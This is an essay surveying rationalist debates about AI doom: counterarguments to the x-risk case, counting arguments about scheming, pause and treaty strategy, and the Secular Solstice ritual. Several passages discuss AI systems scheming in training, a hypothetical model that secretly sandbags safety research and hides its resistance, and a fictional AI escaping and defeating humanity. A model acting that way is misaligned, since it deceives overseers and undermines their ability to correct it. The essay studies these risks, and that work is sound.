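Christiano thought Yudkowsky was too certain, but he still thought AI had a good chance of taking control from humanity. Some members of the community are more optimistic. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope estimated the chance of doom at around 5%. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who gave no figure in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), considered existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

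### Gaps in the basic case

Grace divides the case for doom into three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will be bad, and the systems will be able to overpower humanity. Her most general complaint is that people identify a pressure without measuring it. For example, there may be some pressure toward AI that pursues goals, but that doesn't show how strong the pressure is or how much of it leads to disaster.

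Systems can pursue goals to different degrees. A thermostat barely pursues one, while at the other extreme, Grace imagines a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. This system is close to a utility maximizer, which always takes the action that scores highest by a single standard and so has a reason to control anything that could affect the score.

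A useful system could be much less goal-directed than that. Grace describes a housekeeping robot that follows a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would tidy the house reliably, but it wouldn't invent new ways to do so or try to improve itself. She expects customers to want something between the two, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

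A commenter on Grace's post replies that competition will push developers further, because an AI that tries to be the best possible investor will earn more than one that tries to behave like a human investor. Events have partly supported the commenter. Grace described a possible future in which most customers wanted systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, but companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks. However, an agent that works on a piece of software for a day isn't necessarily a maximizer, so her main point still holds.

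She doubts the second claim because an AI's values may not need to be perfect. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile. Without our dislike of boredom, for instance, the best possible future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet AI image generators almost never leave out the nose. People writing a list from memory may leave out a whole component, but a system that learns from many examples tends to make smaller mistakes.

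Another commenter points out that anyone can see when a face is wrong, but people can't observe values directly and often act against their own. Errors in an AI's values would therefore be harder to find and correct. Grace's comparison is good evidence that AI can learn a complicated human concept, but weaker evidence that developers would notice if it hadn't.

Grace disputes the third claim, arguing that humans owe their power mainly to accumulated knowledge and cooperation. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and von Neumann's arrival did not reduce that to hours. An AI slightly smarter than any person should therefore not be able to outdo a whole society. Taking over the world would also take enormous effort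 and resources, and it isn't worth considering for almost any human goal.

This is a strong objection to scenarios in which a single system is slightly above the human level, but a much weaker one if companies run millions of copies, which would be more like a society. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. She thinks the outcome depends on how much of the world's thinking AI does and how much of that thinking serves the systems' own ends.

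Grace also tests the whole argument by replacing "AI systems" with "corporations". Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from ours and they can do things no individual can, but few people expect them to end humanity. One reply is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders or report a crime. Grace accepts that there may be such differences, but says the argument for doom should then include them. This one is easy to include, because a company that replaced its staff with AI agents would lose that protection.

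In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) contend that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that a slight change to the argument removes them. Even so, Grace could lower someone's estimate of the risk without refuting all three claims. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's counterarguments* rates all three as likely, but says that changing its view of any one would change its overall assessment.

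### Is evolution a good model of AI training?

Pope wrote his objections after hearing Yudkowsky on the podcast Bankless. The most important objection concerns human evolution, MIRI's main example of training that produced the wrong goals. Pope thinks this example provides almost no information about AI, because natural selection and AI training act on different parts of a learner.

| Role | In people | In AI |
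|---|---|---|
| Determines how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Stores knowledge and habits | Connections between brain cells | Weights, the network's adjustable numbers |
| Applies them to the present situation | Brain activity | Activations, the network's temporary calculations |

Natural selection worked on the genome, so it could influence what people found rewarding but could not directly set their values, and each child had to learn most things from scratch. Pope compares evolution's task to landing a plane at a particular airport when all you control is the shape of the fuselage at takeoff. AI training, by contrast, adjusts the weights directly. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could hardly learn to value it, whereas an AI will presumably have a concept of human values while developers are still training it.

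Pope illustrates the difference with ice cream, one of Yudkowsky's own examples. In Yudkowsky's version, people evolved to want foods such as honey and gazelle meat, then liked ice cream even more once it existed. This makes humanity look like a single AI that behaved one way in training and another after release. Pope replies that there were two sets of learners. Ancient people learned to like gazelle because eating it was rewarding, and modern people learn to like ice cream for the same reason. Pope concludes that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions, but admits this isn't easy, because they often use a learned system to assign rewards and don't know exactly what it rewards.

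Yudkowsky called the post "kinda long" and asked Pope for his strongest point. He also thought Pope should have answered the list in *AGI Ruin* rather than an unrehearsed podcast. Pope pointed out that he had already written a separate post about its item on evolution.

Pope is right that evolution is a poor model of a single training run. This also weakens the case for Soares's "sharp left turn", since, as Pope notes elsewhere, people who argue for it often cite evolution. But the worry about wrong goals doesn't depend on evolution. In CoinRun, a single AI learned in one set of conditions and then failed in another by running past the coin, which is the kind of change Pope says evolution does not illustrate. This shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it would happen in a system that has learned from a large part of human writing.

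Pope also disputes Yudkowsky's picture of possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. He argues that only a few training methods work well, and that developers train most powerful systems on similar collections of human text. He concludes that the minds they are likely to build fall in a narrow range, closer to us than the sphere suggests. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers in a network of nearly 30 million. This supports his claim that training leads to a small part of the space, but it doesn't show which goals the minds there would have.

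His last major objection is to treating alignment like computer security. A defense that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt. Training has no such opponent, so Pope thinks a method that produces good values 99% of the time is very close to a solution. Developers could train several systems and have them check one another. If two systems each have an independent 1% chance of being bad, both will be bad in one case in 10,000. But if half of the failures have a cause that affects both systems, both will be bad in about one case in 200. Pope concedes that a bad enough failure would create an intelligent opponent, but he denies that today's research is therefore a contest with one.

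### Knowing human values and caring about them

If Pope is right that an AI will have a concept of human values while it is still in training, MIRI may have overestimated one part of the problem. Matthew Barnett argues this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He separates three things an AI might do:

- understand human values, perhaps without revealing what it knows;
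- give people a reliable judgment of which outcomes are good;
- care about those values and act on them.

Barnett claims that MIRI presented both the second and third tasks as hard, not that MIRI thought a superintelligence would fail to understand us. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about.

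GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and it gave reasonable answers to moral questions. Barnett therefore expected that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. This wouldn't make an AI care about the answer, but he thought it should make MIRI somewhat more optimistic.

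Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting the right thing into its preferences. Barnett objected that Yudkowsky was answering a claim he had explicitly said he was not making.

In a fuller answer, Soares said the hard part of specifying values had always been finding a goal that would still be good when a superintelligence pursued it with all its ability. He said human-level answers to moral dilemmas, such as calling for help when a woman is in labor and your car has a flat tire, don't provide one. He thought the best approach was probably indirect, such as telling the AI to work out what careful people would want, and that most of the difficulty was in making an AI pursue any chosen goal at all.

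Another critic compared Barnett's proposal to phoning a random person and asking what is good, which nobody thinks would solve alignment. A defender replied that a person on the phone would be too slow and know too little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system and judge each step. That advantage matters only if the rest of the system acts on the model's judgment.

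Barnett has the stronger historical argument. The broom in Soares's talk goes wrong because its instructions are incomplete, and language models have proved good at filling in what people leave unsaid. Rob Bensinger of MIRI also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early. But Barnett's conclusion is limited, because he agrees that nobody has solved the problem of making an AI care about what people want. One participant asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. A model that shared them would behave much the same as one that only predicted them, so people who think the models don't really care need a reason other than the models' behavior.

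### The counting argument

One reason people give is that there are many more ways to have bad goals than good ones. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form of this argument. If you draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, you will probably get an X. The LessWrong reviewer's comparison of a superintelligence's goals to lottery numbers has this form, with safe goals as the rare Ys.

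The researcher Joe Carlsmith examined a version of the argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, while an AI that values good behavior for its own sake needs fairly specific goals, so there are "more" schemers that would do well in training.

How much this matters depends on what training favors. Suppose that, for every safe goal that fits the training data, there are *n* unsafe ones, and that training is *b* times as likely to produce any given safe goal as any given unsafe one. The chance of a safe goal is then

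*b* / (*b* + *n*).

If *n* is a million, the chance is one in a million when training favors no option over the others, 50% when *b* is also a million, and 99% when *b* is a hundred million. The count gives the value of *n* but not of *b*.

Nora Belrose and Pope attack the assumption that *b* is small in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They use the same reasoning to reach a conclusion that everyone knows is false. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Each problem could have any of 19,999 answers, so the number of ways to answer every problem while getting those 992 right is

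19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

This number has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these ways give nonsense on new problems. A network chosen from them at random would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, but in practice networks learn to add.

In another experiment, researchers showed that the bad networks exist by deliberately training some that were almost perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training on the same material ended close to these networks but got 98.5% of the new examples right. Larger networks can represent even more bad solutions, yet they usually do better on new examples. Both results show that training does not pick at random from the solutions that fit the training examples.

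Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He would count programs, and a simple rule can be written as a program in a huge number of ways. For example, if every program is 100 bits long and a rule for drawing a straight line takes 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs draw the line. If memorizing the points takes 60 bits, only 2⁴⁰ programs do that. About a trillion times as many programs draw the line, so counting programs doesn't lead to the false prediction of memorization.

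On Hubinger's approach, the question is whether safe goals are simpler than unsafe ones for an AI that already knows a great deal. Barnett's point could help the optimists, because if the AI has a detailed model of human values, a goal that refers to that model may take few extra bits to specify. But the AI will also have a model of what earns high ratings, and a goal that refers to that model could be just as short. One of the post's authors doubted that this reasoning about idealized programs applies to neural networks at all.

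Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said that his estimate of doom would fall if the arguments for scheming were all bogus. He is most persuaded by a looser version, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that the same vague reasoning once led many researchers to expect that large networks would only memorize. That is a good reason to be wary of such intuitions, but Carlsmith's conclusion is much weaker than a claim that scheming is nearly certain.

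The addition test also can't detect scheming, which is a more serious problem for Belrose and Pope. A network that has only memorized its examples fails on new ones, and its developers can then collect more varied data or change the method. A schemer would answer the new examples correctly too. Success on new problems therefore shows that training strongly favors general skills, but not how strongly it favors good motives.

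Belrose and Pope also argue that an AI may have no separate goal for training to get wrong. In their view, a "goal" is only a convenient description of a pattern of behavior. They imagine a hospital program that proposes plans for an operation and chooses the one that a learned model rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it searched through enough plans, it would find an odd one that happened to score well, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than one that involved blackmail.

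That eases the concern about plots but not the concern about the patient. The example also weakens Grace's comparison with faces, because it shows that a standard that works on ordinary cases can fail when a system searches hard for the highest score. Other commenters noted that people have lasting goals, and that job applicants and politicians hide theirs to get ahead. Developers may create similar pressures when they reward AI systems for getting results. Hubinger thinks scheming is unlikely in a model that has only learned to predict text, and worries more about the training that follows.

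### What misbehavior could show

Barnett returned to the subject after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on parables and analogies where it needs evidence. But evidence about real models would not necessarily settle the dispute, because optimists and pessimists could both find support in it.

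Suppose a company discovered that its model did worse work on safety research than on other equally difficult research, and hid this. Pessimists could point out that Christiano and other optimists hope AI will speed up safety research in particular. If a company relied on such a model to solve alignment, it might get poor research without knowing it.

Optimists could reply that the model might have had ethical objections, for instance to teaching other models to evade monitoring. If so, it would seem to have learned something like human scruples, as Barnett might expect. Doing a job badly is also very different from seeking power, and the company would have found the problem before it led to a catastrophe.

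But scruples wouldn't make covert resistance safe. A model that secretly resists its developers for moral reasons is as hard to correct as one that does so for selfish reasons, and its moral judgment could be wrong. Nobody could tell from the poor work alone whether the model cared about ethics or had learned a habit that looked similar. If more training seemed to fix the problem, the company would still have to find out whether the model had improved or had only become better at hiding its resistance.

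The absence of a catastrophe is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that a model is well aligned, or that it is badly aligned but too weak to cause one, in which case it would stop being safe if it became capable enough. To tell which is true, evaluators would need a reliable way to detect bad goals before a model could act on them.

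## Stopping, slowing or joining AI development: the split over strategy

Until about 2022, most members who feared that AI would end humanity worked on making it safe rather than trying to stop people from building it. Many were friends with the researchers whose work they feared. By the end of 2026, some members were campaigning for a worldwide ban, while others worked at the companies building the most advanced AI systems.

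### Why few members opposed AI development

Scott Alexander set out the main reasons against trying to slow AI development in a 2022 post. Activists would mostly slow American companies, especially the careful ones, so someone more reckless would win the race. A worldwide agreement could prevent this but seemed extremely hard to reach. By opposing the companies, the safety community would also lose its friends inside them, who could persuade their employers to take the danger seriously.

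In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) accused people worried about AI of a double standard. They had spent more than a decade trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, but considered it unrealistic to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. Grace had no strong view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI was wise, though her first guess was "probably". She wanted people to think about slowing AI before ruling it out.

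She pointed out that the world often holds back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans, even though the countries that could do it have no treaty against it. Progress can also be slow when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939.

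Grace also thought coordination could take much more ordinary forms than a world government. Researchers could agree on experiments they would not do, chip makers could choose their customers, and public disapproval could influence thousands of decisions about jobs and funding. People all over the world avoid eating sand because they know it is bad for them, and she argued that developers would likewise have no reason to build a certain kind of AI if they understood that it would probably kill them.

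The sand comparison assumes that developers will know which system is the deadly one. AI systems make money long before they are that dangerous, and a company can sincerely believe its next model is safe. Cloning also offers far less profit and military value than AI. Grace's examples show that societies can restrain a useful technology, but they are weaker evidence that societies could restrain AI for long.

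Grace's essay appeared three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and around that time slowing AI became a much more common goal in the community. Grace thought doom was far from certain, so people didn't have to be as pessimistic as Yudkowsky to favor trying to slow AI.

### From a six-month pause to a worldwide shutdown

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to step in if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but none of the leading companies paused.

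Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. A week later, in *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted countries to shut down the big clusters of chips, track every chip sold and lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improved. He wrote that they should be willing to destroy an illegal data center with an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

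Many readers took this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky replied that he meant states enforcing an international agreement, and that attacks by individuals would be wrong and would not work. The article was a major change of strategy for him. In *AGI Ruin* he had discussed a pivotal act by a single group, but now he was asking governments to stop the race.

Joep Meindertsma founded the protest group PauseAI in the Netherlands that spring. It campaigns for a treaty to pause development of the most powerful systems until people know how to build them safely. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders now thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments stopped the race.

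### Did people who feared AI speed it up?

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025), who knew the community well, harshly criticized the turn to public campaigning. Landau-Taylor argued that people who warned about superintelligence had helped to create the companies they now wanted to restrain, because their insistence that AI could become supremely powerful had made ambitious people want to build it.

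Much of the evidence linking the community to AI companies concerns funding and introductions. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI months later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and Karnofsky joined its board. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic, citing concerns about alignment. Effective altruist conferences gave AI companies a place to recruit.

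Landau-Taylor says this was predictable. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might inspire people to speed up the research. Both agreed that it might, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh this risk. He expected activists to repeat the mistake in Washington. If they convinced the US government that AI was the key to the future, he thought, it would develop AI for the military rather than regulate it to a halt.

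He also doubted that delay would help. He thought American institutions were getting worse, so the government might be less competent if superintelligence arrived in 2032 than if it arrived in 2027.

Readers debated *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on LessWrong, where one called it the best sociological account of the subject they had seen, without endorsing its conclusions. The most important reply was that most people who want to buy time want it for alignment research, not for better government. Technical knowledge usually accumulates, even when institutions decline. Another commenter doubted that even 100 years of work would solve the problem and had come to put more hope in making humans more intelligent, although others thought this might also speed up the development of dangerous AI.

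One reader also questioned whether government involvement would be so bad. They estimated that about $0.1 billion a year is spent on AI safety and about $200 billion on making AI more capable. If a government added $10 billion to each, safety spending would grow about 100-fold and capabilities spending by 5%. This argument is good only if the government cares about both and the safety field can use the money. Others objected that the essay treats many groups as one movement, and that most policy organizations work on things like transparency rather than a pause.

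Landau-Taylor's history is more convincing than his advice. People worried about AI clearly helped DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic get started. It is much harder to know how far they sped up the field, because Google already had its own deep learning team when it bought DeepMind in 2014, and rising computing power would have attracted investors anyway. In arguing about delay, he overlooks the main reason for wanting one. But his history is a reason to doubt that warnings about AI can only slow it down.

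### The book and its treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares took their warning to the general public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" is a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. The book argues that nobody can reliably give such a system safe goals, then tells a fictional story about an AI called Sable that escapes from its company, acquires money and human helpers, and engineers a disease. The story is meant to show that an AI without a body could defeat humanity, not to predict how events would go.

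They propose a treaty under which international inspectors would monitor every large collection of AI chips. They suggest that anyone without supervision be limited to as few as eight of the best chips of 2024. Those chips could perform roughly 10²³ operations in a year. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so training GPT-4 on eight chips would take about 200 years.

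A limit on chips would not be enough by itself. If better methods cut the necessary computation to a third every year, the 200-year job would take less than a year after five years of progress. The proposed treaty would therefore also ban research that makes AI more efficient, and would let its members bomb a data center if a country refused to stop. Landau-Taylor had already objected that under Yudkowsky's earlier version of this plan, the limit would keep falling and the surveillance would keep growing. He also thought the ban would have to last at least 50 years if people were waiting for a generation with enhanced intelligence to solve alignment. He nevertheless called the plan the only political proposal that would help if its premises were true.

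In his review, Alexander similarly thought the treaty was roughly what the authors' premises called for, and compared it to the way countries already control nuclear weapons. He was less sure of the premises themselves, and found the story about Sable unconvincing because it depends on a sudden technical leap.

Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism, objected mainly to that leap. She argued that the book's case needs a fast takeoff, which Yudkowsky had defended for years, but the book hardly argues for one. Max Harms of MIRI replied that developers still get only one first try with a system able to take over, however gradually they approach it. This repeats Yudkowsky's exchange with Christiano. Collier is right that the book needs an argument about speed to support its near-certainty.

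Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, was more critical. He thought the authors relied too heavily on evolution and moved too quickly from an AI with imperfect goals to one that would kill everyone. He considered the ban very unlikely to happen and possibly harmful. For example, if only the leading companies stopped, others could catch up, and more companies would be racing when development resumed. This is a serious problem for a partial ban, but it would matter much less under the treaty in the book, which would stop the other companies too.

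Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, written from outside the community, described the book as an extreme proposal resting on thought experiments and unexamined premises. Few rationalists denied that AI might be very dangerous, but they disagreed about whether the danger was certain enough to justify so drastic a remedy.

### Should worried people work at AI companies?

Many of those who thought a treaty unlikely joined AI companies instead. Anthropic is the main example because its founders share many of the community's fears. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, hopes to start a "Race to the Top". Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when new employees chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once several have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

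He admits that the strategy works better if Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In the mainly critical *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 accepts that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success gives it influence over policy. But CA23 describes the strategy as a race to the most capable AI that Anthropic can control, followed by a pause for alignment research that would use up its lead, which CA23 expects to be less than a month.

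Others distrust how Anthropic uses its influence. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* accuses the company of using the language of safety to recruit rationalists and effective altruists while lobbying against regulation. Anthropic's record on regulation is more mixed than that. In 2024 it asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, a California safety bill, and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed another California bill, SB 53.

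In a post that *AI 132 Part 2* quotes, Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organization, accused effective altruists of wanting Anthropic to win the race. In an informal poll in the same discussion, about 26% of the effective altruists who answered wanted to pause AI, which suggests they are more divided than she claimed.

Alexander renewed the argument in late 2026 when he criticized a position he called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). Its supporters believe that safety-minded employees should quit and safety-minded companies should stop, whatever their rivals do. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander still prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore wants to preserve Plan C, in which the most careful companies stay ahead, pause near the point of real danger,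 and use their lead to make one system safe before the others catch up.

Alexander's worry is that SURA makes Plan C less likely to work. A simple calculation shows why people disagree. If *q* is the chance of a global pause, *a* the chance of survival with one and *c* the chance without, the overall chance of survival is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*c*.

Suppose that *a* is 80% and that a campaign of resignations raises *q* from 10% to 15% but cuts *c* by a fifth because careful people have left.

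| Chance of survival without a pause | Overall chance before the campaign | Overall chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 46% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 15.4% |

The same campaign hurts someone who is fairly hopeful about alignment and helps someone who is nearly hopeless about it, so most of the old dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky carries over into this one. Both effects are also disputed. Alexander suspects that SURA would make even a global pause less likely, whereas Mowshowitz thinks that people who quit and raise the alarm help bring one about, and that moderate versions of SURA might not damage Plan C at all.

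Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, attacks Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He learned from Alexander's essays to prefer methods that work better for good people than for bad ones, such as honest debate. He argues that racing to build powerful AI because you trust yourself with it is a method anyone can use, and nearly everyone trusts themselves. He thinks Plan C amounts to open nationalism about AI, despite its gentler tone.

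Pace (2026) quotes Alexander's reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander agrees that people should first try their hardest to reach a bargain, but does not think the better side should surrender if that fails. He opposes war, for example, but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace instead compares joining the AI race to a militia's plan to overthrow Mexico's government before drug cartels do, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He doubts that a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia.

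Alexander's comparison fits best if a careful company would probably build a safe system, because its victory would protect people. Pace's fits best if even the careful company's AI is likely to kill everyone. Neither comparison shows which is true. Someone who works on alignment may also have a better case for staying at a company than someone who makes its models more capable.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes how one company could pause without giving up on competing. It would halt its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals did not follow. It would lose some of its lead but keep its staff. Irving warns that a promise to pause once others do is not necessarily easier to get than a unilateral pause, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing.

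### Slowing without stopping in 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included senior executives. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The 2023 letter, by contrast, had asked companies to pause immediately.

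Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and seeking cooperation with China while keeping export controls.

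Amodei's November essay turned this into a five-part outline for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can build better AI, and government power to hold back risky training. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training.

The plan differs from a halt most clearly in its speed limit, which would slow development without stopping it. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a new generation would otherwise take four months, a 90-day wait would reduce progress from three generations a year to fewer than two. If AI cut the time to one month, the same wait would reduce progress from twelve a year to three. The limit therefore matters most in the runaway case Yudkowsky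 described to Hanson, where each improvement arrives sooner than the last. With a fixed wait, a hundred generations could not fit into one year. But the wait does not limit how large each improvement is.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects enormous benefits from it, and believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that things will go well if everyone does their job.

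In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project says he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so slowing down alone could not provide the time. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about an international deal, and then negotiate one. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

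Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei. Their bill would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until federal safeguards were in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). An American law could stop American companies, but without an agreement with other countries it would not answer the objection Alexander raised in 2022, that someone else would win the race.

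## How members live with a high estimate of doom

To form a subculture, the community's most pessimistic members would need to share distinctive practices as well as the expectation that AI will kill everyone. These could include ceremonies or ways of deciding how to work and whether to have children. The most visible candidate for such a practice is Secular Solstice, a winter celebration of songs and speeches.

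### Secular Solstice

Raymond Arnold, a web developer and former Catholic, held the first Solstice with 19 friends in a New York apartment in December 2011. In *Designing Ritual*, he explains that he took the content from the Sequences and the form from his family's Christmas Eve, where the songs move from silly to serious. The guests put out the lights one by one as the songs grew darker, then sang about a better future.

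When Arnold described the evening on LessWrong, one reader asked what would happen if the community sang about an idea for ten years and then learned it was false, since people might want to keep the song out of tradition. Arnold replied that his first rule required organizers to reconsider every ritual each year and change at least one they had never changed before. But a moving song about extinction is hard to reconsider, because it can make the danger feel more certain without offering evidence.

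Arnold first hoped to reach people well beyond LessWrong. In *Solstice/Ritual/Megameetups, 2013* (2013), he planned a large New York event for humanists and skeptics and a smaller one for LessWrong readers. The next year he flew to the Bay Area for a Solstice that others had organized, which he describes in *State of the Solstice 2014* (2014). People now celebrate the Solstice in several countries, including Britain, New Zealand and Russia, but Arnold acknowledges that it has largely become a rationalist tradition.

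On December 6, 2025, nearly 500 people filled a Berkeley music hall for the Bay Area's Secular Solstice. Royster's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday*, published by Interfaith America, describes a live band, a 28-person choir and chandeliers that dimmed as the program grew sadder. At the darkest point, Arnold sat on the edge of the stage and said, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He thought this might be the last Solstice.

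The songs that followed were more defiant, and the lights came back up. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read an adaptation of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on nuclear war. He hoped that people would be working, teaching and playing with children when AI came. Yudkowsky's advice was that "going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue."

Arnold's own estimate of doom was above 50%. In *Future Proofing Solstice*, posted a few days before the event, he says he had worried since 2022 that the ceremony could not help people face extinction in a healthy way. His *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025) explains that he wanted people to grieve in advance so that a vague fear would have less power over them, and that he was not trying to change anyone's beliefs. He expected fewer than a quarter of the audience, or at most about 120 people in a 490-seat hall, to share his pessimism.

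One attendee, Amanda Luce, wrote afterward that the service "was for the AI Doomers". But Solstice is a practice of the wider community, and many people who go are not especially pessimistic. Anna Tchetchetkine, who led the 2023 event, told Royster that she was "not as doomy" as Arnold, though she found his fear plausible. In *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, a Christian who works at an AI safety office describes attending in Berkeley and disagreeing with the evening's overall narrative. Ozy Brennan, who organized the 2024 event, focused it on the daily lives of people who don't expect to shape the future, and some of the people most worried about extinction felt left out. Arnold thinks repeating the 2025 theme every year would be a bad mistake.

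A small minority felt alienated or annoyed by the evening, according to Arnold's feedback data. One person who had left the 2024 Solstice feeling defiant left this one angry and sad. They called it "Depression as a service", but were glad Arnold had tried it. Arnold had held three rehearsals, inviting people he expected to dislike the theme, and he offered refunds to anyone who left feeling worse.

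Someone who stayed away complained that people could gain status by being sad in front of everyone. Arnold thought this was a real concern. He thinks the community's pessimistic predictions are about right, but that its pessimism can still do harm. For example, he thinks members were right to lock down early during the Covid pandemic, but that a year later many were stuck in living arrangements that were probably too cautious.

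In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a hostile account of the community, Duncan (2026) argues that the 2025 event supplied everything religions traditionally do, including fellowship, ritual and a shared story. Arnold intended the resemblance. But the form of a ceremony doesn't show why people hold the belief behind it, since someone could sing about extinction after years of studying the arguments or because their friends were singing.

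### Work, savings, children and grief

Ruby Bloom's *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) gives advice for the rest of the year. Bloom had written a shorter guide in April 2022, after Yudkowsky published "Death With Dignity" and companies presented impressive new AI models. He compares his situation to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everyone is ill, including him. He wonders whether the chance of a good outcome is 3% or 5%.

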